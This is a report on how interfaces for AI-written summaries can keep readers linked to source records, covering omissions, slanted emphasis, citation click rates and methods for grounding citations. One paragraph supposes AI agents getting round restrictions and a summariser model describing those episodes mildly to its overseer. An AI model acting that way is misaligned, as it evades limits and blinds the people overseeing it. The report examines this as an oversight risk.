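# Interface designs that keep readers of AI summaries connected to source material

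## How a summary separates a reader from the records

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from a larger body of material. People in many organisations now read these summaries instead of the material itself. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three tools that summarise patient charts: Epic's chart summariser, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers AI summaries of interview transcripts that can run past 50 pages. Executives save hours by reading AI summaries instead of full articles, according to Birchall (2026) in *Hachette’s CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a ‘worse C-suite'*.

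A reader who saves time by using a summary knows the material only through that summary. If it is wrong or incomplete, the page may show no sign of the problem. Reading interfaces (the screen that shows the summary, plus any links, notices and routines around it) differ considerably in how much contact with the source material they preserve.

In this report, a *record* is one item of source material, such as an incident report, a clinical note, a letter or a transcript. The *summariser* is the AI model together with its prompts and the retrieval software that selects what the model reads. A *claim* is one checkable statement in a summary, and a sentence may contain several.

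### The incident briefing

Suppose that the staff of a safety agency file 5,000 incident reports a week, and a summariser turns them into a 12-sentence briefing for the agency's head. Each sentence stands for more than 400 reports on average. One week, the briefing leaves out 150 reports, or 3% of the total, that describe near misses with a common cause, in which nobody was harmed but somebody easily could have been.

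The summariser could omit this pattern without malfunctioning, and every word of the briefing could still be accurate. Three per cent of 12 sentences is about a third of a sentence, so a summariser that allocated space strictly by volume would have no room for the pattern. The agency head would still want to know about 150 warnings of one fault, because finding such patterns is a main reason for collecting incident reports.

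### From the records to the reader

The agency head learns about an event through a series of steps: people collect records, software filters them, a model summarises what is left, an interface displays the summary, and a person reads it. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

Some information never enters the records, and no summariser can recover it. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, held a video meeting with Dutch commanders about Maccabi Tel Aviv football supporters. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, could not establish what the Dutch officers had said, because nobody had recorded the meeting and the officer who attended had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

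Filtering leaves some existing records out of a summary. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to try Epic's summariser on recent patient charts and analysed their written comments on 147 summaries. The tool could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output combined. Technical limits of this kind drew 27 comments, and one physician complained that only two notes had fitted in. The tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models can take far more text. Kahl and colleagues give limits of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout. But 5,000 reports of 300 words each would total 1.5 million words, or roughly two million tokens, so many systems would still have to filter the week's reports, or summarise them in batches and then summarise the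 summaries. A filter that ranked reports by severity of injury would discard near misses first. Retrieval software also has unintended biases. The literature review in *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of search results rely too heavily on certain sources and that the underlying retrieval models have biases of their own.

The next stage is writing the summary, and its best-known failure is invention. West Midlands Police sent a report on the same supporters to the local group advising on whether to admit them to a match. The report included a November 2023 fixture between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that did not exist. One interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, although the chief constable had told them, and later a parliamentary committee, that the force had used no AI for the report. Invention also occurs in clinical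 notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined three commercial "scribes", which draft these notes from consultations. Two of them produced notes of telephone calls that documented a physical examination.

Distortion is subtler, because the claim has some basis in the source. In one chart that Kahl's physicians reviewed, a cardiologist had assessed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, but the summary listed it as moderate. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that 9 of 90 news summaries contained a wholly made-up claim, but that misattribution accounted for the largest share of inaccuracies. Typically, one person had said X and another had said Y, and the summary attributed both statements to both people. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer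 Patients* (2026) also found mostly small errors, such as a wrong date or a symptom described as improving without enough evidence.

An *omission* is information in the records that matters to the reader's decision but is missing from the summary. One of Kahl's physicians noticed that a summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had read did. There were 46 comments about missing information and 5 about invented or erroneous content. These comments came from ten people and concerned an old model, so they are better evidence that omissions were the more common complaint than of how often omissions occur. Other evidence also points to omissions as a common problem. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review candidate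 omissions in 25 hospital summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much later model. The summaries had a mean of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each, counting those confirmed by at least one clinician.

Counting omissions is harder than counting inventions because a summary has to leave things out, and which omissions matter depends on the reader. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some of their omissions occurred because the tool used the same prompt for emergency doctors and family doctors, who look for different things in a chart.

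A summary has slanted emphasis when its wording or selection leans one way, even if all its facts are correct. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people in London, differing only in gender, and had several models summarise both. In one pair, Google's Gemma wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Across all the summaries, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Both were small models from 2024. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which also used small, older models, found that the framing of a text changed, for instance from neutral to positive, in about 15% of summaries for most models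 and in 34.5% for the worst.

The way a summary is displayed affects how easily a reader can check it against its source. In the Home Office's pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the designers deliberately left these references out to reduce technical complexity. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search the whole transcript for its origin.

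Asylum caseworkers with an AI summary got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That may be too strong, because caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and people read faster when they already know the outline. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* that the tool is an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. But caseworkers read its output before they decide, and *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) points out that they are not required to check that output against the transcript.

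### Why the failures do not show

To notice an error in a summary, a reader has to compare the summary with its source, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a Google search Glassman made for the chance of having fraternal twins by the mother's age. An AI answer gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35 and cited a source, and a second answer box further down gave the same figures. Both boxes drew on the same web page, although they looked like independent confirmation. Glassman opened the page and found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproduction, and that the rate for women under 35, which both boxes had left out, was higher still. The numbers were correct, but nothing on the results page indicated the restriction or the omission.

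Omissions are the hardest errors for a reader to notice. A knowledgeable reader may find an invented claim odd, but missing information leaves nothing in the output to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They add that a summary with full factual support can still lack a decision or a condition that changes the meaning. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, together with the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed, where chance would give 50%. Human reviewers may do better. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. Unlike a reviewer, though, the agency head has only 12 sentences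 and no reports to check them against.

The table below applies each failure to the incident briefing.

| Failure | What the briefing might contain | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the model | A fair account of the reports that passed the filter | The filter's rule, and the reports it excluded |
| Invention | A site closure that appears in no report | The absence of any report behind the sentence |
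| Distortion | "Leaks and fires at two sites", where one site had a leak and the other a fire | The two reports |
| Omission | Nothing about the 150 near misses | The reports that no sentence draws on |
| Slanted emphasis | "Minor procedural variations, resolved locally" | The original wording, or another account of the same reports |

The Home Office's experience after the pilot suggests that such failures rarely come to light unless someone checks for them. All asylum caseworkers received the summarising tool in April 2026. Using freedom of information responses, Illingworth found that specialists had since checked 203 summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22%. They also scored each summary on whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary could not fail on that criterion alone. According to figures in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the Open Rights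 Group, which campaigns against the tools, the checks covered 0.3% of the summaries written between April and July. That implies a total near 70,000, of which about 15,000 would have failed if the checked summaries were roughly typical. The inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months, a very wide gap even allowing for Illingworth's point that voluntary channels always under-report.

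### Honest error and steered summaries

An honest error, such as misreading a date or merging two speakers, has no consistent direction, so it is as likely to alarm the reader as to reassure them. A *steered summary* pushes the reader towards a conclusion through its selection or wording. The steering may be deliberate, as when a prompt asks for good news first, but it can also be a side effect of training. Google, for example, presumably didn't intend Gemma to play down women's illnesses. Stored information about the reader can also change what the system selects. In the experiments of *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), AI agents changed which news outlets they cited when they had a stored memory of the user's preferred outlets, Republican identity or distrust of the media. An irrelevant memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference.

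The West Midlands report contains both kinds of error, though people made most of the errors. The phantom fixture looks like a plain mistake by a search tool. Most of the others lean in the same direction. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at an earlier match at 5,000, but the Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. It described Maccabi supporters throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch records show one Maccabi supporter being thrown into a canal. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias.

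Whether errors lean in one direction determines which checks work. If errors are scattered, checking a handful of claims gives a reasonable idea of how many are wrong, and a second summariser will often make different errors. A summary that steers the reader can pass a check of every claim, because each may be true. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities, so Gemma's slant came almost entirely from what it left out and how it phrased the rest. The distinction between scattered errors and steering is not sharp. A summariser that always drops rare patterns has no stake in the outcome, but the agency head will still conclude every week that things are calmer than they are.

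The distinction matters most when the records describe the conduct of AI systems. Suppose the 5,000 reports come from logs of AI agents at work, and the 150 near misses are occasions when an agent got round a restriction without causing damage. The summariser may well be the same model as the agents, or one with much the same training. If that training has left it with a tendency to describe such episodes mildly, its summaries will understate the reports an overseer most needs, every week. Rickman's study concerned gender, so it gives no estimate of how often this happens. But it does show that one model can slant records that another of similar size summarises evenly, which is a reason to test the particular model in use.

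### Five features and two questions

Designers have five main ways to reconnect readers with the records. *Sentence-level citations* link each sentence or claim to the record or passage that should support it. *Drill-down* lets the reader move from a summary statement, through any intermediate groupings, to the individual records. A *statement of omissions* lists what the summariser left out or never received. *Side-by-side summaries* from independent models let the reader see where two accounts of the same records disagree. An *unfiltered sample* gives the reader original records chosen by a rule that neither the summariser nor staff with a stake in the outcome control.

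Two questions apply to each feature: whether readers use it, and whether they judge better when they do. Most readers seldom open a source even when the link is in front of them. Those who do use a feature may not judge better, because they have to notice a bad choice by the AI and also be able to evaluate it, and a feature can make people more confident without helping with either. For the agency head, use means opening a link or reading a few of the reports. Better judgement would mean finding out about the 150 near misses, or at least not concluding from 12 calm sentences that it had been a quiet week.

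## How often readers open the sources

Citation use is the easiest to measure because software can log every click. Researchers have logged clicks by people reading for their own purposes and by people doing set tasks, and have also asked people to describe their habits. The figures range from below 1% to more than a third. The first kind of log is the best guide to unprompted reading, and it suggests that designers should expect readers to open a source a few per cent of the time at most.

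### Logs of everyday reading

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places at the top of many results pages. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% and 16% of these visits, respectively.

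The 1% is a share of visits, not of people. About 520 of the 900 people made at least one search that produced a summary during the month, and they averaged roughly 24 such searches each. At a 1% click rate, the average member of this group would open a cited source about once every four months.

Pew's researchers had to infer clicks by comparing the next address a person visited with the first three links cited in the summary. They collected those links by rerunning the searches in April, when the summary might have cited different pages. Both the three-link limit and the reruns could have caused them to miss clicks. They could also have overcounted, because a click on a link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results counted as a click in the summary. But for the true rate to be as high as 10%, the method would have had to miss about nine in ten clicks, which seems unlikely.

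Google tends to summarise longer searches and questions, so the gap between 15% and 8% might reflect what people were asking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same browsing data, using a regression that controlled for the form of each search and each person's general tendency to click. The gap remained, although observational data can't prove that the summary caused it. In the same regression, someone whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above the mean had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a search result.

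Readers rarely opened references even before AI summaries existed. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged interactions with references on the English Wikipedia for four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding editors and bots. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). Of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited, 93% received no clicks. The overall rate is only loosely comparable with Pew's 1%, because people using a search engine are often looking for a page to visit, while people reading an encyclopedia article have usually found theirs. Still, the comparison gives no sign that AI summaries have made readers less willing to open a reference.

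Most of the Wikipedia clicks were probably not attempts to verify a claim either. Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with otherwise similar long ones and found average click rates of 0.68% for the short ones and 0.27% for the long. When an article grew between October 2018 and April 2019, its click rate tended to fall. We would expect both results if readers follow references mainly to find out more. If so, readers will click few sources in a briefing that feels complete, whether or not it is accurate.

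Good logs from chatbots are scarcer. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes an OpenAI document with data on clicks on publishers' links in ChatGPT. Links in the main answer had a tiny click rate, while links in the sidebar and citations had rates of 6% to 10%. This account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence, but the gap makes sense if most people who reach a list of sources have already decided to look at one.

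### People asked to judge an answer

Click rates are higher in experiments. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of each answer. The students received no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine systems, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference, and they were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were poor.

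The students knew that their job was to assess accuracy, yet most of the time they didn't open a source. A sample of twelve is too small to give a precise rate, but the result suggests that reminding readers to check the sources may not be enough.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran a larger online experiment with 199 people. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per head. Every question came with a chatbot's answer that included links to sources, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that ran a Google search, or go anywhere else on the web. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

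For all six questions, 82 participants (41%) opened at least one page that was not an AI tool. Another 63 (32%) never did, and the remaining 54 did so for only some of the questions. Yazan and colleagues modelled the decision to check and found that it varied greatly between people but hardly at all between questions. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people were more likely to check a question they thought would be hard for a chatbot. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

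That last result suggests that readers don't recognize which answers need checking, which is a problem for any design that leaves checking up to them. The questions were obscure, so participants had little chance of noticing an error unaided. Experts reading about their own field might do better.

The 41% is almost certainly higher than the rate in daily life. Participants knew that the software was recording their tabs, received a small reward for accuracy, had a search button beneath every answer, and had nothing else to do. Pew's panel members were also tracked, but over a month of ordinary browsing, in which most searches were presumably a step towards something else.

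Yazan and colleagues also found that the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search. Counting citation clicks may therefore underestimate how much readers check, perhaps badly, when they have another way to find the facts. In Pew's data, a person who doubted a summary and searched again would count as continuing to search. The head of the safety agency has fewer alternatives because no public search engine covers the week's incident reports, although phoning the site might work just as well.

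Checking the chatbot's answers did not reliably improve participants' accuracy. Opening more non-AI pages made no detectable difference, possibly because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results are misleading. Consulting another AI tool was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the chatbot had been right. It seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them avoid *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI output. A warm style with emojis also made participants agree with the chatbot's wrong answers more often.

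### What people say they do

Surveys suggest much more clicking than the field logs. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism, about a third of respondents said they always or often click through to the sources of AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a nationally representative British study that the polling company Ipsos ran for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. In that study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. Reeves writes from the publishers' side, but publishers complaining about lost visitors have no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people click.

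These answers are hard to reconcile with Pew's 1% click rate. Suppose a third of readers do click often, and "often" means only one summary in five. If they see as many summaries as other readers, their clicks alone would bring the overall rate to nearly 7%.

Part of the gap arises because Ipsos asked people what they would do, and saying you would open a source is easier than opening it. Surveys also count people, while logs count visits, so someone who opens a source once a month and remembers it may sincerely report a habit. Forgetting probably matters too, because people remember an answer they read and accepted in ten seconds less well than one they looked into. Some may also overreport opening sources because it sounds responsible. The surveys and logs cover different countries, dates and products, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not a gap this large.

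Logs are better than surveys for estimating how often people check sources. Surveys may still be useful for comparing groups if the groups overstate their clicking to a similar degree. About a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month told Ipsos that they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. The pattern for trust was less obvious, since around a third of people felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and around a third felt no need if they completely trusted it. An agency head who receives a weekly briefing from their own staff is a habitual reader with a trusted source, and these answers would predict less clicking on both counts.

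Admissions of *not* checking are more believable, since people have little to gain by making them. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about the references in scientific papers and received 94 valid responses. Of the peer reviewers, 76.7% said that they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. Peer reviewers are a useful comparison for readers of a briefing because scrutinising the text is their job. However, "thoroughly" is a demanding standard, and a reviewer who opens three references out of forty might well say that they don't meet it. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically studied whether researchers' accounts of their checking match what they do.

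### Professional tools and senior readers

Clinical record summaries should provide better evidence, because clinicians are accountable for how they use them and the software keeps detailed logs. Scout, a tool built at Duke University's health system, answers questions about a patient's chart and cites sources for every claim. Selecting a citation opens a card with the source note or data point. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 80,465 tasks that 2,635 people gave Scout over 11 months, about 40% of which were requests to summarise or synthesise. The paper reports who used the tool, what they used it for, what it cost and how long they waited for responses, but its main text doesn't report how often they opened the citations.

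An earlier trial of Scout leaves the same gap. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff complete cases with the tool and with the ordinary record system, and asked them to verify Scout's output. Cases took 37.6% less time with Scout, and senior physicians who did not know which method had produced each result judged the work no less accurate. The paper does not report how many citations anyone opened, so it isn't clear whether participants checked quickly or did little checking. In a separate pilot, users rated only 4.2% of Scout's responses. This gives some idea of how rarely busy people do optional tasks, though rating an answer is different from checking it.

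Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, watched 46 clinicians use summaries in which clicking any sentence opened the matching passage in the patient's notes. The clinicians could inspect as many sentences as they liked. The researchers recorded every session, but the published results contain only usability scores, which were high, and favourable comments, with no click counts. One of the researchers works for a vendor, Abstractive Health, but the more general problem is that people can like having a link without using it. Buyers should ask the supplier how often each user opens a citation, since an average could hide a split like the one Yazan and colleagues found.

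No published logs appear to show how often senior decision-makers open sources, so estimates for a briefing have to start from other readers and could reasonably be adjusted up or down. An agency head may open sources more often than those readers because they answer for the decisions that follow, know the subject, and may recognise a claim that looks odd. But they are also short of time and may assume that someone on the staff has already looked at the sources.

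The median AI Overview in Pew's data was 67 words long, so a 12-sentence briefing of about 240 words is roughly equivalent to three or four of them. If the agency head opened sources at the same rate per overview, they would open about two a year. The true figure could easily be several times higher, or zero. With a single reader, the population average matters less than whether that person tends to check, which the agency can find out by logging source openings for the first couple of months. Any particular percentage seems less likely to carry over to the agency head than the finding that readers don't check wrong answers more often than right ones, at least for claims on which the reader has no independent knowledge.

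### When a low click rate is acceptable

Some readers get what they need without clicking. On desktop computers, Wikipedia shows a reference's details in a box when the reader holds the cursor over its number. Piccardi and colleagues counted a hover when the box stayed open for more than a second. The hover rate was 1.4%, two and a half times the desktop click rate. A reader can learn from the title and publisher that a claim comes from a newspaper and not a blog, but not whether the newspaper supports the claim. If the box contained the supporting passage, the reader might be able to check the claim fully by hovering, and a tool that logged only clicks would miss that check. Rates also vary between designs because checking a source takes longer in some than in others.

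A low rate also matters less when a summary has many readers. If each of *n* readers independently has a 1% chance of checking a claim, the probability that at least one of them checks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 readers but under 10% for ten. Wikipedia benefits from having many readers in this way. According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), its references received more than 14 million clicks in one month of 2019, and a reader who finds a bad reference can correct the article for everybody. But real readers are not independent. They tend to click the same references, which is how 93% of the cited addresses could receive none of those 14 million clicks.

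Other readers benefit only if the person who finds the error can get it fixed. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and got the totals wrong. Yeh and colleagues note that the output looked plausible and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke's team first corrected that task, then changed the instructions Scout follows for all users. Checks by a few people thus protected thousands of others, most of whom may never have opened a citation on a drug dose.

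The incident briefing has one principal reader, so it has no such protection by default. The agency could add some by having an analyst open the sources for all 12 sentences before the briefing goes out. How often the agency head clicks would then matter much less. But neither the analyst nor the head would find the 150 near misses by opening sources, because no sentence mentions them and so there is no link to open.

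## Attaching a source to each sentence and testing the link

An analyst who opens the sources for all 12 sentences of the incident briefing will catch errors only if the links lead to the right text. A passage *supports* a claim when it is enough on its own to establish the claim. Two products' citations can look identical but meet this standard at very different rates, so a buyer needs to know how a product makes its citations and how often the cited passages support the claims.

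### Four ways to produce citations

The simplest way to get citations is to ask the model for them. The prompt supplies numbered passages and tells the model to put a number, and perhaps a short quotation, after each claim. This takes little effort, but nothing ensures that the model follows the instruction. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested this method with two small open models in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 34 out of 100 for citing the right document but only 13 for quoting the right passage in it. F1 penalises both wrong and missed citations. Citations also clustered on the earlier documents, with 81.8% going to the first two of five on biomedical questions. With thousands of reports in a prompt, a similar bias could let file order determine which incidents the model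 cites. An agency can test for this by shuffling the reports and running the summariser again.

In a second-pass system, the model writes the text first, and the software then looks for a source passage to match each sentence. *MPR-CiteG* (2026) splits an answer into sentences, compares each one with the candidate documents and attaches citation markers, leaving generic sentences unmarked. The paper says this guarantees traceability, but the rule to cite every factual claim is part of a prompt, which a model can fail to follow.

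In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations in a second pass. They used four datasets and mostly one small model. On a question-answering dataset, the most advanced second-pass method found 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the most advanced method that cited while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the reference citations, while the second pass scored about 75% on both. They recommend the second pass for high-stakes work. But human reviewers found citations that were made up, or that pointed outside the reference sources, in 37% of second-pass outputs and 41% of outputs cited during writing.

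In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model choose quotations before it writes anything. The model copies out relevant passages, and software drops any that it can't find in the documents. The model then groups passages that belong in the same sentence and writes one sentence from each group. The group serves as that sentence's citation. When Google's Gemini summarised sets of documents this way, the average cited text per sentence fell from 844 tokens to 93, and every sentence had a citation. Slobodkin and colleagues report that the shorter citations cut the effort of checking by more than half.

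However, an automated support score fell from 88.7 to 79.5, perhaps partly because 844 tokens of text are more likely than 93 to contain the evidence. The summaries also overlapped slightly less with human-written ones. On question answering, the support score rose from 49.8 to 78.7. The method ensures that every sentence has a chosen source passage, but the model can still add something that the passage doesn't contain.

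A system can prevent such additions by showing only quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for research papers that answers entirely in passages copied from them. The tool can still choose the wrong passages. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for selecting the same words as human annotators, who found the choice difficult themselves. A briefing made of 12 quotations also couldn't include the sentence "150 reports describe the same fault", because no single report contains it.

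The remaining option is to have software enforce or correct the quotations. In constrained decoding, software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation, and during a quotation it allows only tokens that match the document. This guarantees exact wording. In Yeginbergen's tests, however, the software had to start again, up to three times, when a model broke the required format, and it sometimes ended with no valid answer. Both models found the right passages more often when they could quote freely and the software replaced each inexact quotation with the closest source text.

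Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers using its Claude models, is a commercial example. The software splits each document into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite. Claude writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and the software converts them into page numbers or character positions and copies the cited text from the document. Customers can define their own units, such as one block per incident report. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, credits Matt Yeung with the term "deterministic quoting" for the general idea of copying quotations without letting the model rewrite them.

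Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents supplied, but not that the cited passage is relevant. Customers pay for slightly more input when they use the citation feature, but they don't pay for the quoted text as output. Anthropic warns developers who extract data fields to check that each value has a citation, since some may not. Claude can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text, so an agency that receives handwritten forms would have to transcribe them first.

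| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes markers as it goes | Nothing | Extra output for any quotations |
| Second pass matches finished sentences | No more than a search for each sentence | Another processing step, and no evidence of where the sentence came from |
| Quotations first, then sentences | A chosen passage behind each sentence | Several model calls, and possibly a weaker summary |
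| Software restricts pointers to real text | The quoted text exists in the record | Failed outputs, or reliance on a vendor's feature |

Designers can combine these methods, but no combination guarantees support, which someone has to measure.

### Measuring whether the links hold

Ordinary code can easily check whether a quotation appears in the source. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which deals with reports like those in the incident briefing, calculates a grounding rate, the share of the model's quotations that exactly match the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) applied this kind of check to 5.4 million quotations in a database about plants and animals, and 90.12% matched. Some failures came from formatting or from quotations taken from fields outside the searched text. Both papers warn that a match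 shows only that the words are in the source, not that they support the claim.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured support in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 222 clinical questions to 14 models. Another model had written the questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each claim. Their unit of measurement was the *claim sentence*, a sentence with at least one checkable claim. They counted each citation towards the nearest claim sentence before it.

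The study uses four measures:

- **Citation coverage** = claim sentences with at least one citation ÷ all claim sentences
- **Verbatim compliance** = citations whose quotation matches the cited section ÷ all citations
- **Claim support** = claim sentences that their matching quotations fully support ÷ claim sentences with at least one matching quotation
- **Certified claim rate** = claim sentences that their matching quotations fully support ÷ all claim sentences

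Code checks the quotations, allowing for small formatting differences. An AI judge, deepseek-v4-flash, then decides whether the quotations support the claim, using only the question, the claim sentence and its quotations. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 91% and 89%.

Only the certified claim rate combines all the stages. The other three rates can't be multiplied together, because verbatim compliance counts citations while the others count sentences. For claude-opus-5, 645 of 658 claim sentences had a matching quotation (98.0%), and the quotations fully supported 244 of those 645 (37.8%). The certified claim rate is therefore 244 ÷ 658, or 37.1%. The table compares claude-opus-5 with a stronger and a weaker model.

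| | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.4 | claude-haiku-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim sentences | 658 | 536 | 345 |
| With a matching quotation | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) | 195 (56.5%) |
| Fully supported by it | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) | 86 (24.9%) |
| Added by a new search | 316 | 92 | 47 |
| Supported after the search | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) | 133 (38.6%) |

For both claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4, 98% of statements come with an exact quotation, but one model's quotations support the statements about twice as often as the other's. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 98% figure without revealing this difference. The smaller claude-haiku-4.5 failed mostly at the quotation step, by misquoting or by adding a recap without citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, describes the older measures of citation precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of citations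 that support their claims, and recall is the share of claims with adequate support. Recall is closer to the certified claim rate, so it is more useful to request from a vendor.

For sentences that went beyond their quotations, the new search in the table had the judge model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the models had read. It usually found some, which raised claude-opus-5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the model's shortfall therefore seems to have come from poorly chosen quotations rather than invented claims. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because code confirmed that the new quotations were real, but no separate judge confirmed that they filled the gap. Even so, a second search before publication looks like an easy improvement for any product that already quotes its sources.

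The percentages depend on the set-up. Over three runs, the certified claim rate for claude-opus-5 was 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline figure is the lowest of the three. A stricter judge, grok-4.3, found full support for 29.6% of claude-opus-5's quoted claim sentences, compared with 37.8% under the main judge. The original prompt had asked for a "short" quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for one that supported every point in the claim, the certified rate rose to 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.2% for gpt-5.4. The gap between the two models persisted throughout. Buyers should run the test on their own records, with the prompt they plan to use, instead of relying on a published score.

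At the original rates, quotations would fully support four or five of the briefing's 12 sentences with claude-opus-5 and nine with gpt-5.4. Both figures are probably too high, because each clinical question came from a single guideline section that should contain the answer, while a sentence in the briefing may summarize 400 reports.

### What partial support looks like

The better models rarely attached a quotation that gave the claim no support at all. Of the 401 quoted claim sentences from claude-opus-5 that lacked full support, 399 had partial support. In one, the model wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12 weeks. In another example, glm-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and a cholesterol reduction of at least 50%, but its quotation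 included only the drugs' names and none of the numbers.

Zhang and colleagues call this an *unsupported addition*, and it accounted for 347 of the 401 cases. Another 40 inflated the strength of a recommendation, such as by turning "should" into "must". Nine widened the group a statement applied to, and five turned an association into a cause. These last three types are less common but may do more harm in a briefing. If a report says that leaks began after a valve was replaced, a summary sentence saying that the new valve caused them could send the agency after the wrong supplier. A reader who glances at the quotation will see the valve and the leaks mentioned and may well accept the causal claim.

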